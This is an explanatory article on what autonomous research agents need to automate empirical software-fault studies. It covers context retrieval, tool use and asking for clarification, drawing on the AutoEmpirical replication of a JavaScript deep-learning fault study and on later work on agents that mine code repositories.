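# What an end-to-end autonomous research agent needs: context retrieval, tool use and knowing when to ask for clarification

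## Background: an empirical study as a task for an agent

An end-to-end autonomous research agent is a system that carries out a whole empirical study, from the question through data collection and analysis to the reported finding, with little human help. It is built around a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to continue any text it receives. An empirical study uses observations to answer a question, such as how often a treatment works or why a certain kind of software breaks. Software is a convenient subject for testing these agents because most of the raw material (code, bug reports and discussions among the people who fixed the bugs) is already text, and much of it is public. In *AutoEmpirical*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to automate a study of software faults and named three abilities that an agent still needed: to retrieve code and documentation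 during the work, to use tools such as static analysers and debuggers, and to recognise ambiguous cases that call for a question.

### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model by itself only produces text, so it cannot open a file, run a program or search the web. It becomes an agent when another piece of software, the harness, gives it instructions and tools and carries out the tool calls it writes. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness first assembles a text containing the user's request, some standing instructions and a description of each available tool. The model then produces either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a short structured piece of text such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it produces a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the result to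 the end of the text and sends the full text back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call. That message is usually the answer, but it can also be a question to the user, in which case work stops until the user replies.

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs [large language models] autonomously using tools in a loop". A research agent is an LLM in such a loop that is given a research task and is free to choose its own steps.

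The model keeps nothing in memory between calls, so everything it needs to take into account must be in the text it receives, which is called its context. Models process text as tokens, each a short word or a piece of one, and a model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can handle in one call, including its own output. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill the window. Codex then replaces the history with a shorter version, which may omit details that seemed unimportant at the time. A larger window would not remove the problem because, as Anthropic points out, models recall facts from their context less accurately as the context grows.

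This is one reason to let an agent look things up as it goes (dynamic retrieval) instead of giving it a fixed set of material at the start. *Agentic Repository Mining* (Härtel, 2026) compares it to what a person does with a repository, the project folder that holds a program's code and its history. The person copies the repository, switches to the relevant version, searches for the name of one component, and may find a second component that matters more and that nobody would have thought to include beforehand. Each command depends on what the last one turned up. Dynamic retrieval takes longer, and an agent with poor guidance can use up much of its context on dead ends.

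### The steps of a study

A study of what causes faults in web pages that use machine learning might collect the following bug report. The example is invented, but real users have posted similar complaints.

> Our page labels webcam pictures with TensorFlow.js. It is fast at first, but after a few hundred predictions it gets slower and slower. Reloading the page helps for a while. Is this a bug?

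TensorFlow.js is Google's library for running machine-learning models in JavaScript, often in a browser. A prediction here is one pass of a picture through the model. The study requires assigning a root cause to this bug report.

Quan, Chen and colleagues (2022) did such a study by hand in *Towards Understanding the Faults of JavaScript-Based Deep Learning Systems*. Their procedure is a good example of an empirical workflow, the chain of steps that leads from a question to a finding. They wanted to know what goes wrong in such systems, why, and how developers fix it. They searched GitHub, a site where software projects keep their code and bug reports, found 924 candidate repositories and kept 72. From these they collected 3,859 issues (bug reports and similar posts) and narrowed them to 684, partly with automatic rules and partly by reading. They labelled each fault with its symptom, root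 cause, type of fix and location in the software. They then counted the labels, compared the counts across parts of the software, and used the results to advise developers.

Quan and colleagues dropped issues that nobody had answered, and during labelling they dropped those with unclear descriptions. Our constructed bug report, a four-sentence complaint about a slow page, might well have been dropped at either step. Dropping vague complaints makes faults look easier to explain than they are. If the report stays in, the root cause it is labelled with determines which of the study's recommendations it supports. Quan and colleagues advise web developers to take more care with the library's functions, and the library's developers to test their own code more thoroughly.

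### What the text leaves open

The symptom, a slow page, is easy to recognize. A slowdown that builds up over hundreds of predictions and goes away on reloading suggests that something is accumulating, probably in memory, but the text doesn't show what it is. The page's author may have forgotten to release memory. The library may have a leak of its own; Quan and colleagues describe a signal-processing function in TensorFlow.js that did not release its intermediate results in time. The cause may also be the browser or an old copy of the library. On Mozilla's bug tracker, a developer investigated a page that used more and more graphics memory until none was left. The developer saw what looked like the same leak in both Chrome and Firefox, but not with a newer version of TensorFlow.js.

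Users' own accounts of a problem often end before anyone finds the cause. Lee (2021), in *predicting many images ends up OOM error of GPU*, told the TensorFlow.js discussion group that an application ran out of graphics memory after 400 to 500 images, although Lee had called the library's clean-up functions wherever they might help. The first people to answer asked for the code and the number of tensors in memory (tensors are the arrays of numbers in which the library holds its data), and asked whether the application was keeping the images themselves in memory. Lee replied that the memory figures were not rising, which led one of them to wonder whether the library itself had a leak. The thread ends without a diagnosis.

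Sigurdson (2018), in *tensor flow internal memory leak?*, reported a page that kept freezing. After Sigurdson believed the memory problems were fixed, the page still ran at only about two frames per second on a phone. An annotator who read only the opening post could easily have recorded a memory leak as the cause and missed at least part of the problem.

### What documentation, code and tools would add

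The library's documentation supplies a fact that is missing from the constructed bug report. According to TensorFlow's platform guide, when the library does its arithmetic through WebGL, the browser's interface to the graphics processor, it stores tensors in graphics memory that the browser does not free automatically. The programmer has to free it by calling `dispose()` on a tensor or by wrapping code in `tf.tidy()`, which frees every tensor the code created except those it returns. Most JavaScript values don't need this, so a programmer could easily forget to do it.

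That makes a forgotten call plausible, but it takes the code to find one. Say the page contains this function, also constructed:

```js
async function classify(picture) {
  const pixels = tf.browser.fromPixels(picture);
  const input = pixels.toFloat().expandDims(0);
  const output = model.predict(input);
  return output.data();
}
```

Each call creates four tensors (the pixels, the same values as decimal numbers, those decimals with an extra dimension, and the output) and disposes of none, so 1,200 remain after 300 predictions.

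A static analyser is a program that inspects code without running it and reports possible faults, or the paths data can take through the code. If it had a list of the TensorFlow.js functions that create tensors, it could flag `classify`, because no path through that function leads to `dispose()` or `tf.tidy()`. It could check every other file in a large project the same way. The warning would not prove that `classify` slows the page down, or even that the page ever calls it.

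To check this, somebody has to run the page. A debugger, which pauses running code so that a person or an agent can inspect its state step by step, could stop the page at the tenth prediction and again at the three-hundredth to compare the two. According to TensorFlow's API reference, `tf.memory()` returns the number of tensors and, under WebGL, the number of bytes they take up in graphics memory. If the number of tensors has gone up by four with every prediction, the page is accumulating tensors as the code suggests. `tf.profile()` counts the new tensors from a single stretch of code, so running it on `model.predict` alone would help to distinguish a leak in the library from one in the page.

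If the count stays flat, the cause may be stored shaders, the small programs that run on the graphics processor. TensorFlow.js compiles a shader when an operation first needs it and keeps it for later inputs of the same shape. In an old GitHub issue, preserved on Lightrun as *Operations with variable tensor sizes cause GPU Memory leaks*, graphics memory kept growing even though the code disposed of every tensor and `tf.memory()` showed no sign of a leak. A user commented in 2020 that each new input size added another shader to a cache that the library never emptied. The issue dates back to versions from 2018 and the comment is only a lead, but one can test it by giving the page pictures of a single size and checking whether the slowdown goes away.

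Some of these instruments disturb what they measure. For example, TensorFlow.js's debug mode logs every operation and makes the page much slower, which is a problem when investigating why a page is slow.

### Why careful annotators may still disagree

Two annotators who have all of this evidence and agree about what happened in the machine may still choose different labels, even if the cause is the simplest one, the missing calls in `classify`. Quan and colleagues have a category called API Misuse (an API is the set of functions that a library offers to programmers) for faults that come from misunderstanding those functions, and it includes missing calls. Another category, Incorrect Code Logic, includes improper memory management, mostly where programmers have to manage memory explicitly under WebGL. A missing `dispose()` fits both descriptions. If the cause is the store of shaders, one annotator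 can blame the library for never emptying it, and another can blame the page for sending in pictures of ever-changing size. A third might attribute it to the limits of WebGL, which is also on the list.

Quan and colleagues ran into disagreement of their own. Two of them worked through half of the issues to build the list of categories, then labelled the rest independently in five rounds. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

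κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was about 0.39 after the first round. If chance alone would have produced agreement on 15% of the issues, the annotators gave the same label to slightly under half of them. They then discussed every inconsistent label with an arbitrator. Kappa reached 0.70 after the second round and was above 0.90 in the later rounds. It probably rose because the discussions settled how to treat borderline cases, although the annotators may have learned more about the software between rounds.

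Labels like these become the ground truth, the answers that count as correct, when somebody later scores a machine on the same task. In a case like the missing `dispose()`, the ground truth records a convention, so an agent can lose a point for choosing the other defensible label.

### Ambiguous cases and underspecified tasks

An ambiguous case is a single item, such as one bug report, for which the evidence supports more than one label. Härtel's scheme for diagnosing disagreements over labels separates items for which the task definition leaves several labels defensible from items with too little information to determine the right one. This distinction matters to an agent because more searching may supply the missing information but will not determine what a category means. The constructed bug report initially lacks information, but once the agent has the code and the tensor counts, the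 problem may become a dispute about definitions, which debugging cannot settle.

A task is underspecified when its instruction omits a fact that the agent needs to choose between readings that lead to different work. For example, "Find out what share of TensorFlow.js faults are memory problems" leaves several questions open, even if every bug report is clear. Does it cover faults in the pages that use the library, or only in the library itself? How far back should the agent go? (Quan and colleagues left out issues about versions from before 2020 to keep the labelling manageable.) Is a memory problem a symptom or a root cause? "Share" is also ambiguous, because a bug report can contain more than one fault. The 684 issues in the human study contained 700 faults.

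So the agent has to ask different people different questions. If the task is underspecified, it should ask whoever commissioned the study, preferably before collecting any data: "Do you want faults in the library only, or also in the pages that use it?" The answer affects which bug reports the study includes. If a case is ambiguous, the agent can only ask after collecting the evidence, and it needs to ask somebody who knows the labelling rules: "This page never disposes of its tensors. Do we count that as API misuse or as faulty memory management?" If information is missing, the agent needs to ask the user who filed the bug report, who may no longer be available. Quan and colleagues labelled 46 faults Unknown because their causes were too hard to analyse, and an agent needs a similar label.

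A clarification is a question of this kind together with its answer. The simplest measure of how readily an agent seeks clarification is its ask rate, the share of runs in which it asks the user at least one question, although a high ask rate may come from needless questions as easily as from useful ones. The two kinds of trouble are not always clearly distinct. If the same doubt about `dispose()` comes up in twenty bug reports, the gap is in the labelling rules, and one answer should settle all twenty. An agent that handles each bug report in a separate run with a fresh context cannot notice the repetition unless the harness carries over the earlier answers.

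## An attempt to automate a study of software faults

Yu and colleagues released *AutoEmpirical* in October 2025. The paper tested whether language models could carry out a whole study of software faults with minimal human help. They thought such studies were suitable because the procedure varies little and the work requires careful, consistent reading more than new ideas. They repeated Quan and colleagues' manual study of JavaScript deep-learning systems (programs that run neural networks, often in a browser) and compared the models' answers with the original ones.

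Yu and colleagues divided the work into three stages: choosing projects and research questions, deciding which issues report faults, and labeling each fault with a symptom and a root cause. In each stage, a model received text and returned an answer. They describe no tools for looking anything up, so the system was a series of prompts and not yet an agent.

### Choosing projects and questions

In the first stage, the models received the theme of the study and had to name representative open-source projects and propose research questions. All of them named TensorFlow.js, and they added other well-known projects, such as Teachable Machine and Magenta.js. They tended to overlook the smaller libraries that other developers have built on TensorFlow.js and the wider set of 58 applications in the human study.

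Leaving out third-party libraries and applications would have changed the findings. Of the 684 issues that Quan and colleagues analysed, 291 came from 13 third-party libraries and 34 from applications, so a study of TensorFlow.js alone would have missed nearly half of them. It would also have missed one root cause, because all 43 faults caused by a library that needed a different version of TensorFlow.js were in the third-party libraries. Faults in applications more often came from misused functions or from model files that the page could not reach.

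Yu and colleagues call this a kind of myopia and suspect that the models relied too much on cues from repositories. A simpler explanation may be that the human researchers searched GitHub for candidates, while a model that cannot search has to name projects it remembers from training, where famous projects appear most often. Letting the model run the same search would show how much of the problem came from relying on memory. Yu and colleagues give no score for this stage, and in a later conference version they say only that the research questions were reasonable.

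### Deciding which issues report faults

For the second stage, Yu and colleagues drew 250 issues that the experts had accepted as faults and 250 they had not. They gave a model each issue's title, dates, text and comments, and had it decide whether the issue belonged in the study. The prompt contained the experts' own criteria. An issue had to concern deep learning, describe an actual problem and be clear enough to analyse, and could not be unanswered or about an outdated version.

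The conference version, *Towards Automatic Software Faults Analysis* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), reports that the models' accuracy, the share of issues on which each agreed with the experts, ranged from 71% to 78%. The models found most of the real faults but also included too many other issues, such as ones about testing.

That kind of error matters more in a real study than in this sample, where half of the issues were faults. In the human study, only 684 of the 3,859 issues, about 18%, passed the experts' filters. Suppose the best model had read all 3,859 and misjudged 21.6% of the faults and 21.6% of the other issues. It would have kept about 536 faults and 686 other issues, so more than half of its collection would not have been faults. Since the models leaned towards letting issues in, the real proportion would probably have been higher.

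Much of this screening doesn't need a language model. In the human study, automatic rules based on things like dates, labels and keywords removed 2,566 of the 3,175 rejected issues before anybody read them. If the 250 non-faults were a random draw from the rejected issues, these rules would have caught about 202 of them. A short script that applied the rules and accepted everything else would have scored about 90%, well ahead of every model. The script has an unfair advantage, because the same rules helped to produce the right answers. Still, it makes sense to check the dates and labels with code and use the model only for the remaining 1,293 issues, roughly half of which were faults.

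Those remaining issues are the difficult ones, and newer work suggests they still are. *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis* (Gupta, 2026) tested six models on sorting 428 issue reports into bugs that arise in the software itself, bugs that come from outside it, and reports that do not describe a bug. The best system first determined whether a report described a bug and then where the bug came from, and it was 82.7% accurate. Most of its errors were in the first step.

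### Assigning symptoms and root causes

The third stage used all 684 issues. Yu and colleagues put the experts' taxonomy (the full tree of categories, with definitions) into the prompt and asked the models for a label from it. They did this because a model inventing its own categories might come up with a sensible scheme whose names didn't match the experts'. The symptoms fall into five broad groups, such as crashes and poor performance, with up to two finer levels below them. The root causes also fall into five groups, with 17 categories below.

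Only the finest label counted. A model that answered Memory Leak when the experts had chosen Out of Memory lost as much as one that blamed a broken link in the documentation. The accuracies that Yu and colleagues report in the conference version are as follows:

| Model | Fault or not (500 issues) | Symptom (684 issues) | Root cause (684 issues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.4% | 63.6% | 49.1% |
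| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.6% | 67.3% | 47.2% |
| o3 | 75.6% | 75.4% | 46.9% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 75.0% | 64.8% | 40.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.2% | 57.4% | 33.5% |

(The 2025 text credits GPT-4o with the best result on symptoms. The conference version gives that place to o3 and does not list GPT-4o among the five models.)

The best model chose the experts' root cause for slightly under half of the issues. A program that always answered Incorrect Code Logic, the most common root cause, would be right about 23% of the time, since that cause accounts for 163 of the 700 faults.

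The models' score of 49% is also close to the experts' own initial agreement. In their first round of independent labelling, the experts may have agreed on only about half of the issues, before discussion brought them closer together. The models had the definitions, but Yu and colleagues don't mention whether the prompts also explained how the experts had settled borderline cases. The comparison is loose, since the experts were labelling several aspects of each fault and their rate of agreement is only estimated from kappa. Even so, 49% is a better result than it looks, because the models were scored against labels that took the experts rounds of discussion to settle.

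### What the two hours covered

Yu and colleagues report that the pipeline took about two hours, compared with weeks of manual work, a 20-fold speed-up. That ratio implies only about 40 hours of manual work, or one working week for one person. They don't explain how they estimated the manual time, so the exact ratio should not be given much weight, though a model clearly reads issues faster than a person does.

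The bigger problem is that the models did only part of the job. The experts had spent much of their time working out the categories and the rules for including issues, but the models received both ready-made. In the second stage, the models read 500 of the 3,859 issues because Yu and colleagues found the full set too expensive to process.

The stages were also tested separately. The models in the second stage worked on issues from the experts' projects instead of the ones they had named themselves, and the models in the third stage labelled issues the experts had selected. This is a good way to measure each step, but an end-to-end run would never count the faults of a project it missed at the start, and it would assign a root cause to an issue it had included by mistake.

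Yu and colleagues also do not report whether the models' labels would have led to the same conclusions as the human study, which used its labels to work out which faults are common and what developers should do about them. Accuracy alone can't show this. If a model confuses API Misuse with Incorrect Code Logic equally often in both directions, its mistakes cancel out in the totals, but if it nearly always errs in one direction, the study ends up directing its advice to the wrong people. Yu and colleagues could have compared the totals without labelling any more faults.

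The abstract of *AutoEmpirical* also makes the size of the test easy to misread. It describes an evaluation on 3,829 software faults, but the description of the experiment gives 3,859 candidate issues. The second number matches the human study and the conference version, so 3,829 is probably a typing error. "Faults" is also wrong, because most of those issues were not included in the study as faults, and the models were scored on far fewer of them.

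### The agenda for an end-to-end agent

At the end of *AutoEmpirical*, Yu and colleagues say they want to collect data from more published fault studies and test whether models can build and refine a taxonomy themselves, perhaps with several agents debating the categories. Their long-term goal is an agent that runs a whole study with little intervention, and they set out three requirements for it.

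One requirement, which they call context-aware reasoning, is that an agent should fetch source code, documentation and the history of changes as it needs them, and reason about what it finds. Another, tool integration, is that it should gather evidence and test its hypotheses with static analysers, debuggers and version control systems (programs that record every change to a project's code). The remaining requirement, evolving autonomy, is that it should recognise its limits, notice ambiguous cases and ask for clarification.

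All three are sensible, but the experiment gives them little direct support. The models had no tools. They were also never given the chance to ask a question, so the results do not show whether they could tell a doubtful case from a clear one. The category Unknown came closest to an admission of doubt, but Yu and colleagues do not say how often the models chose it. Only the need for code is supported by a result, and that result has other explanations.

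### Was missing code the problem?

When they present the root-cause results, Yu and colleagues write that models may struggle because the issue reports lack code and context. In the agenda, they state outright that models struggle "due to insufficient code context". But every model was given only the text of the issues, and without a run that included the code for comparison, this explanation remains a conjecture. Their explanation also varies. In the introduction, they take the same result as a sign that models need stronger reasoning, and in the conference version, they don't mention the missing code and say that the task requires deeper semantic understanding.

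Every model did much better on symptoms than on root causes, which gives the conjecture some support. A user can see that a page is slow and will usually say so, while the cause may be in code the user never posted. However, causes may also be harder to classify because their categories overlap more. For example, the missing `dispose()` fits both API Misuse and Incorrect Code Logic.

The human study gives some reason to doubt the conjecture. Quan and colleagues describe labelling the faults from each issue's title, description and discussion, largely the same kind of text the models had. The experts also knew the software, and they probably saw some code, because they quote from developers' fixes and record where each fix was made. But if the text was enough for them in most cases, missing code cannot account for most of the models' errors. For the 46 faults that the experts labelled Unknown,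 reading the code might lower an agent's score, since finding the real cause would count as a mistake.

Two experiments from 2026 come closer to a test because they varied what the model could consult. *When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026) introduces BugReAct, a labelling agent that can search the documentation of eight programming libraries and two developer forums. The agent labelled bugs in software built around language models. On posts from the Hugging Face forums, a discussion site for machine-learning developers, BugReAct matched 39.4% of the human labels when it had only the post's title and body, and 59.3% when it also had the replies that an annotator had marked as solutions.

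So missing information can greatly reduce accuracy, even for an agent that can look things up. The information that helped here was a person's solution to the problem, though, and the human annotators had relied on such solutions for their own labels. Giving an agent a solution is very different from giving it the code and letting it find the cause. The issue records in *AutoEmpirical* included the comments, at least in the second stage, so its models may often have already had a developer's diagnosis.

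In the other experiment, extra material made almost no difference. *Automated Root-Cause Subclassification and No-Code Fix Generation for Invalid Bug Reports* (Gön, Dinç and colleagues, 2026) examines reports that need no change to the software, for example because the user had chosen a wrong setting. Models assigned each of 188 such reports about the Brave browser to one of seven causes. Their F1 score, where 1 is perfect, falls when a model gives a label to the wrong reports or misses reports that should have it. The best score was 0.65 with the report alone, 0.66 when the system also retrieved wiki articles and similar past reports, and 0.64 with a web search. With so few reports, these differences may come down to two or three labels.

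Gön and colleagues' annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.57, which they note limits how high any model can score in practice. Some of a model's apparent errors fall within the range of human disagreement. Their result shows that more context won't necessarily improve the labels. It does not refute Yu and colleagues, because Gön and colleagues did not retrieve source code and used reports where the code was not at fault.

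One could settle this for the JavaScript faults by having the same model label the same issues three times: from the text alone, from the text and the code as it stood when the user filed the report, and from the text and the experts' rulings on borderline cases. If missing code was the main problem, adding the code should help more than adding the rulings. Later experiments have given agents the whole repository, but for other labelling tasks.

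Anyone who runs this test will need different models, since the ones in *AutoEmpirical* have long been superseded. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet as retired on February 19, 2026, two months before the conference at which Yu and colleagues presented their short version. The 49% therefore shows what some models did in 2025 and is no guide to what current ones can do. Running a current model would still be an easy way to check the conjecture. If it did far better with the same text, the text must have contained more of the answer than the older models could extract. However, the experts' labels have been public since 2022, so one would first have to rule out that the model had learned them in training.

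### How researchers use language models in such studies

*AutoEmpirical* was more ambitious than most work of its kind. In *LLM-Assisted Empirical Software Engineering*, Gomes, Selb and colleagues (2026) reviewed how researchers use language models to study software and the people who make it. They examined 8,641 papers published between 2020 and 2025 in 12 leading journals and conferences, and found 50 that used a model to support the research itself or tested how well a model could do so. These 50 papers contained 69 separate tasks for a model.

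Most of the tasks are in processing and analysing data, and few are in planning a study. None are in reporting, although some papers mention help with writing in terms too vague to classify. In 31 of the 69 tasks, the model sorted items into categories or screened them against criteria, as in the second and third stages of *AutoEmpirical*. Gomes and colleagues suggest that researchers prefer tasks where mistakes are easy to detect and do limited harm. *AutoEmpirical* has the same imbalance in its measurements, with exact scores for the labels but only an impression of how well the models planned the study. The review counts what researchers have published, so it cannot show that models are bad at planning.

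In 42 of the tasks, the model did the work with little or no human intervention, and in just one it offered advice and left the decision to a researcher. Gomes and colleagues also found little use of agents that plan several steps and call tools, so most of this literature does not cover the three abilities on Yu and colleagues' list. Of the 50 papers, 29 reported no limitations of using a model, and many of the benefits reported in the others were reasons given in advance for using a model rather than measured results.

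Some researchers keep people closely involved. *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs* (2026), a study of faults in a component of the machine-learning library PyTorch, used GPT-5 to summarise 123 issues and record when each problem occurred, what triggered it and what the user saw. The researchers then used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 to group the bugs by root cause, and two of them reviewed every annotation the models had produced. Checking everything is manageable with 123 issues, but with thousands it would use up much of the time the models save, which is a reason to send people only the doubtful cases.

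## Agents that look up their own evidence in a code repository

Yu and colleagues gave their models a fixed text for each issue, so the models' 49% on root causes does not show what a model could do if it looked at the code. In April 2026, Härtel compared models that received context prepared by a researcher with models that had to find their own by running commands in a copy of the repository, although the labelling tasks were different from Yu's.

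### The comparison

The items and their human labels came from four earlier studies, one of them by Härtel. The tasks involve commits and pull requests. A commit is a recorded set of changes to a project, with a short message from its author. A pull request is a set of proposed changes that other developers review before accepting them.

| Item | Number | Question | Prepared context |
|---|---|---|---|
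| Changed line in a bug fix | 212 | Does the line contribute to the fix, or is it something else, such as a test or documentation? | The part of the change around the line |
| Review comment | 135 | Does it discuss a potential security defect? | The comment, the discussion around it and other data on the pull request |
| Commit | 129 | Does it correct a fault, adapt the software to new needs or improve existing code? | The commit message |
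| Repository | 172 | Is it an engineered project, useful to people other than its developers? | The list of files and the README, a project's introductory page |

All the models worked from guidelines close to those of the original annotators. Except in a test of memory, they could also answer "unclear".

Five of the eight configurations answered from a single prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B each reasoned in writing before answering. Sonnet also ran once without written reasoning, and once with little more than the item's name, to check whether it remembered the answer from training. The other three were agents, two built on Sonnet and one on Mistral. One Sonnet agent, called the "native" agent below, used the provider's own format for tool calls. The other Sonnet agent wrote its commands as plain text between two tags, and the harness stopped the model at the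 closing tag to run the command.

Running eight configurations on 648 items gives 5,184 attempts. Excluding 212 attempts on changed lines, which the memory test did not suit, and 29 others that failed leaves 4,943 valid classifications.

Each agent could run commands in a shell inside an isolated environment with a fresh copy of the repository and no internet access. Härtel saved the pull request data there as files, since the agents could not fetch it from GitHub. The limit was 50 steps, but no agent reached it. The Sonnet agents averaged about 10 steps and the Mistral agent about 6, with more for repositories and review comments than for commits and lines.

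### Following a lead through a project's history

The agents mostly read small pieces of files. In one run that Härtel prints, the agent looked for a pull request's title in a data file. It used `grep` to select the lines containing a given text, then `head -1` to keep the first of them, so only the title entered its context.

Lyu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSZZ*, describe a longer search. Their agent starts from a commit that fixed a bug and looks for the commit that introduced it. Instead of a full shell it has five tools, each built on a command of the version control system Git. In one case, the bug was in the part of the Linux kernel that communicates with storage devices, and the fix had changed a driver file called `mv_sas.c`. The agent took ten turns, which went as follows:

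1. It ran `git blame`, which shows the commit that last changed each line, on the lines that the fix had altered. One commit came up often.
2. It opened that commit with `git show`. The commit had replaced indirect function calls with direct ones, a mechanical clean-up, so the agent ruled it out.
3. It used `git grep` to search the whole project for the function `sas_notify_phy_event_gfp`, and found it in several files outside the driver, including `sas_event.c`.
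4. It tried `git log -S`, which finds commits that added or removed a given text. This led nowhere.
5. It switched to a function from before the clean-up, `notify_port_event`, and traced its history with `git log -L`. That turned up a 2017 commit that had rewritten how the system handles events.
6. It spent the last four turns checking this commit's changes in several files, with another `git grep` to confirm that a function called `sas_alloc_event` first appeared there.

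The 2017 commit was the right answer. It was four years older than the fix, and the faulty code was in a file that the fix did not change. Context prepared from the history of `mv_sas.c` would probably not have included that commit.

### Accuracy

In Härtel's experiment, the agents were about as accurate as the same models given prepared context. The table shows accuracy in percent with 95% credible intervals. A prompt too long for the model counts as a wrong answer.

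| Task | Sonnet, prepared | Sonnet agent, native | Sonnet agent, plain text | Mistral, prepared | Mistral agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | 55.2 (51–60) | 56.1 (51–61) | 53.8 (49–58) | 54.7 (50–59) | 49.5 (45–54) |
| Review comments | 57.0 (52–62) | 59.3 (54–64) | 63.7 (59–68) | 57.0 (52–62) | 58.5 (54–63) |
| Commits | 91.5 (87–94) | 89.9 (85–93) | 89.1 (84–92) | 89.9 (85–93) | 89.1 (84–92) |
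| Repositories | 83.1 (79–86) | 87.8 (83–91) | 84.3 (80–88) | 70.9 (66–75) | 78.5 (74–82) |

Always choosing the most common label would score 37% on lines, 36% on review comments, 50% on commits and 53% on repositories.

The intervals come from a statistical model in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the configuration and on the item:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + θ))

Here α is the configuration's ability and θ is higher for easier items. Since every configuration labelled the same items, the model can separate ability from easiness. The intervals cover accuracy on these items and would be wider for new ones. For the native Sonnet agent on a fresh sample of 212 lines, a standard calculation gives an interval of roughly 49% to 63%.

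Härtel treats a gap of less than five percentage points as no practical difference. By that standard, all three agents very probably matched their counterparts with prepared context on commits, and both Sonnet agents very probably did so on lines. The Mistral agent had the clearest gain, with a 78% probability of being more than five points better on repositories, but also the most likely loss, with a 51% probability of being more than five points worse on lines. Over all 648 items, the native Sonnet agent answered 466 correctly and Sonnet with prepared context answered 455. The Mistral agent answered 434 correctly and Mistral with prepared context answered 431.

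The repository task is a weak test of how well an agent looks things up, because Sonnet scored 82% when given only the repository's name. It may have known many of these projects from training.

Llama had the best score on commits, 93.8%, though it ran only with prepared context because it did not call tools reliably. Härtel also writes that on review comments, every model with prepared context scores below the agents once overlong prompts count as errors. But in the paper's results, Llama scored 61.5%, higher than two of the three agents.

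### Cost as the material grows

The native Sonnet agent cost $0.085 per item, 3.2 times as much as Sonnet with prepared context. The plain-text agent cost 2.5 times as much, and the Mistral agent cost 1.2 times as much as Mistral with prepared context. At these rates, labelling the 684 issues in Quan and colleagues' study would cost about $58 with the native Sonnet agent and $18 with prepared context, a trivial difference compared with the cost of weeks of a researcher's time.

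Agents cost more because every step resends the whole context to the model. Sonnet's provider charges a tenth of the normal price for text stored from an earlier call, which cut the Sonnet agents' costs by 35% to 40%.

The cost of using prepared context rose with its length, while the agents' cost hardly changed because they read only parts of the material. Once the prepared material exceeded about 30,000 tokens, the plain-text Sonnet agent was cheaper. Nine of the prepared prompts for Llama, seven for Sonnet and three for Mistral did not fit into the context window, but no agent exceeded its window.

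Härtel considers this robustness the agents' main advantage, but it made a difference for only about 1% of the items in this experiment. A rule for shortening long discussions would also have avoided the failures, though it might have removed the comment that mattered. The experiment excluded nine repositories larger than 1,000 MB, so it does not cover the largest projects.

Risse and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, tested how the number of candidate commits affects an agent on the same task as Lyu and colleagues. They gave the agent a fix and a folder of every earlier commit to the files the fix changed, sometimes more than a thousand. Neither the cost nor the number of tool calls was strongly related to the number of candidates. The agent's F1 score stayed above 0.80 for up to 1,000 candidates and fell to 0.72 beyond that.

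The agent did this by searching for short strings from the fix, typically about 21 characters long. For example, one fix replaced a call to `fsleep()` with another function, because `fsleep()` must not run in that part of the kernel. The agent searched the candidates for `fsleep` and found the commit that had added the call. For each fix, it ran fewer than three such searches and opened about ten files on average.

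### What a tie means

A tie can still count in the agents' favour, because no researcher had to choose their material for each task. However, somebody still had to put the pull request data into their environment.

On commits, agents that could read the whole repository did no better than models that saw only the commit message. This tie doesn't support the idea that more context makes labels more accurate. But the experiment changed both how much material was available and who selected it, so poor choices about what to read could have offset a benefit from the extra evidence.

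Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, varied only what the models were given to read. Three newer models, working from a single prompt, labelled why developers had made each of 618 commits. They agreed with the human labels at a kappa of 0.69 to 0.71 when given the commit message and the code change, and 0.68 to 0.74 when given the message alone. The code change didn't help, but two people who labelled 100 of these commits agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.68, and labels this noisy could hide a modest improvement.

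### The missing "unclear" answers

Human labelers marked 86 of Härtel's items as unclear. The native Sonnet agent never gave that answer, and the other two agents each gave it correctly once. This lowered their scores, particularly on review comments, where 44 of the 135 labels were "unclear" and an agent that never gave that answer could score at most 67%. The native agent was right on 80 of the 91 comments that had a definite label (88%), compared with 59% of all 135.

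Härtel suspects that wider access makes agents confident enough to choose a category. That can't be the whole explanation, because Sonnet with prepared context also failed to recognise any of the unclear items. It answered "unclear" six times, but all six items had definite labels.

For the changed lines, "unclear" meant that fewer than 75% of the original annotators had agreed on a label. To match that label, a model had to predict that people would disagree, which is different from reporting its own uncertainty. Still, if a research agent almost never reports uncertainty, a researcher can't tell which of its labels to check.

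### Disputed labels

In 254 cases, at least two of the six main configurations (those other than the memory test and the run without reasoning) disagreed with the human label. Härtel examined 100 of them and gave each one of four diagnoses:

- **Update label:** the evidence supports a different label from the original one.
- **Keep label:** the original label is right and the models were wrong.
- **Specification:** the guidelines allow more than one label.
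- **Unresolvable:** there is too little information to decide.

| Task | Update | Keep | Specification | Unresolvable | Examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | 7 | 6 | 18 | 3 | 34 of 128 |
| Review comments | 20 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 28 of 59 |
| Repositories | 4 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 23 of 52 |
| Commits | 6 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 15 of 15 |
| Total | 37 | 17 | 40 | 6 | 100 of 254 |

The models were plainly wrong in only 17 of the 100 cases. Weighting each task by its number of disputes barely changes the shares, which become about 33% update, 18% keep, 42% specification and 7% unresolvable.

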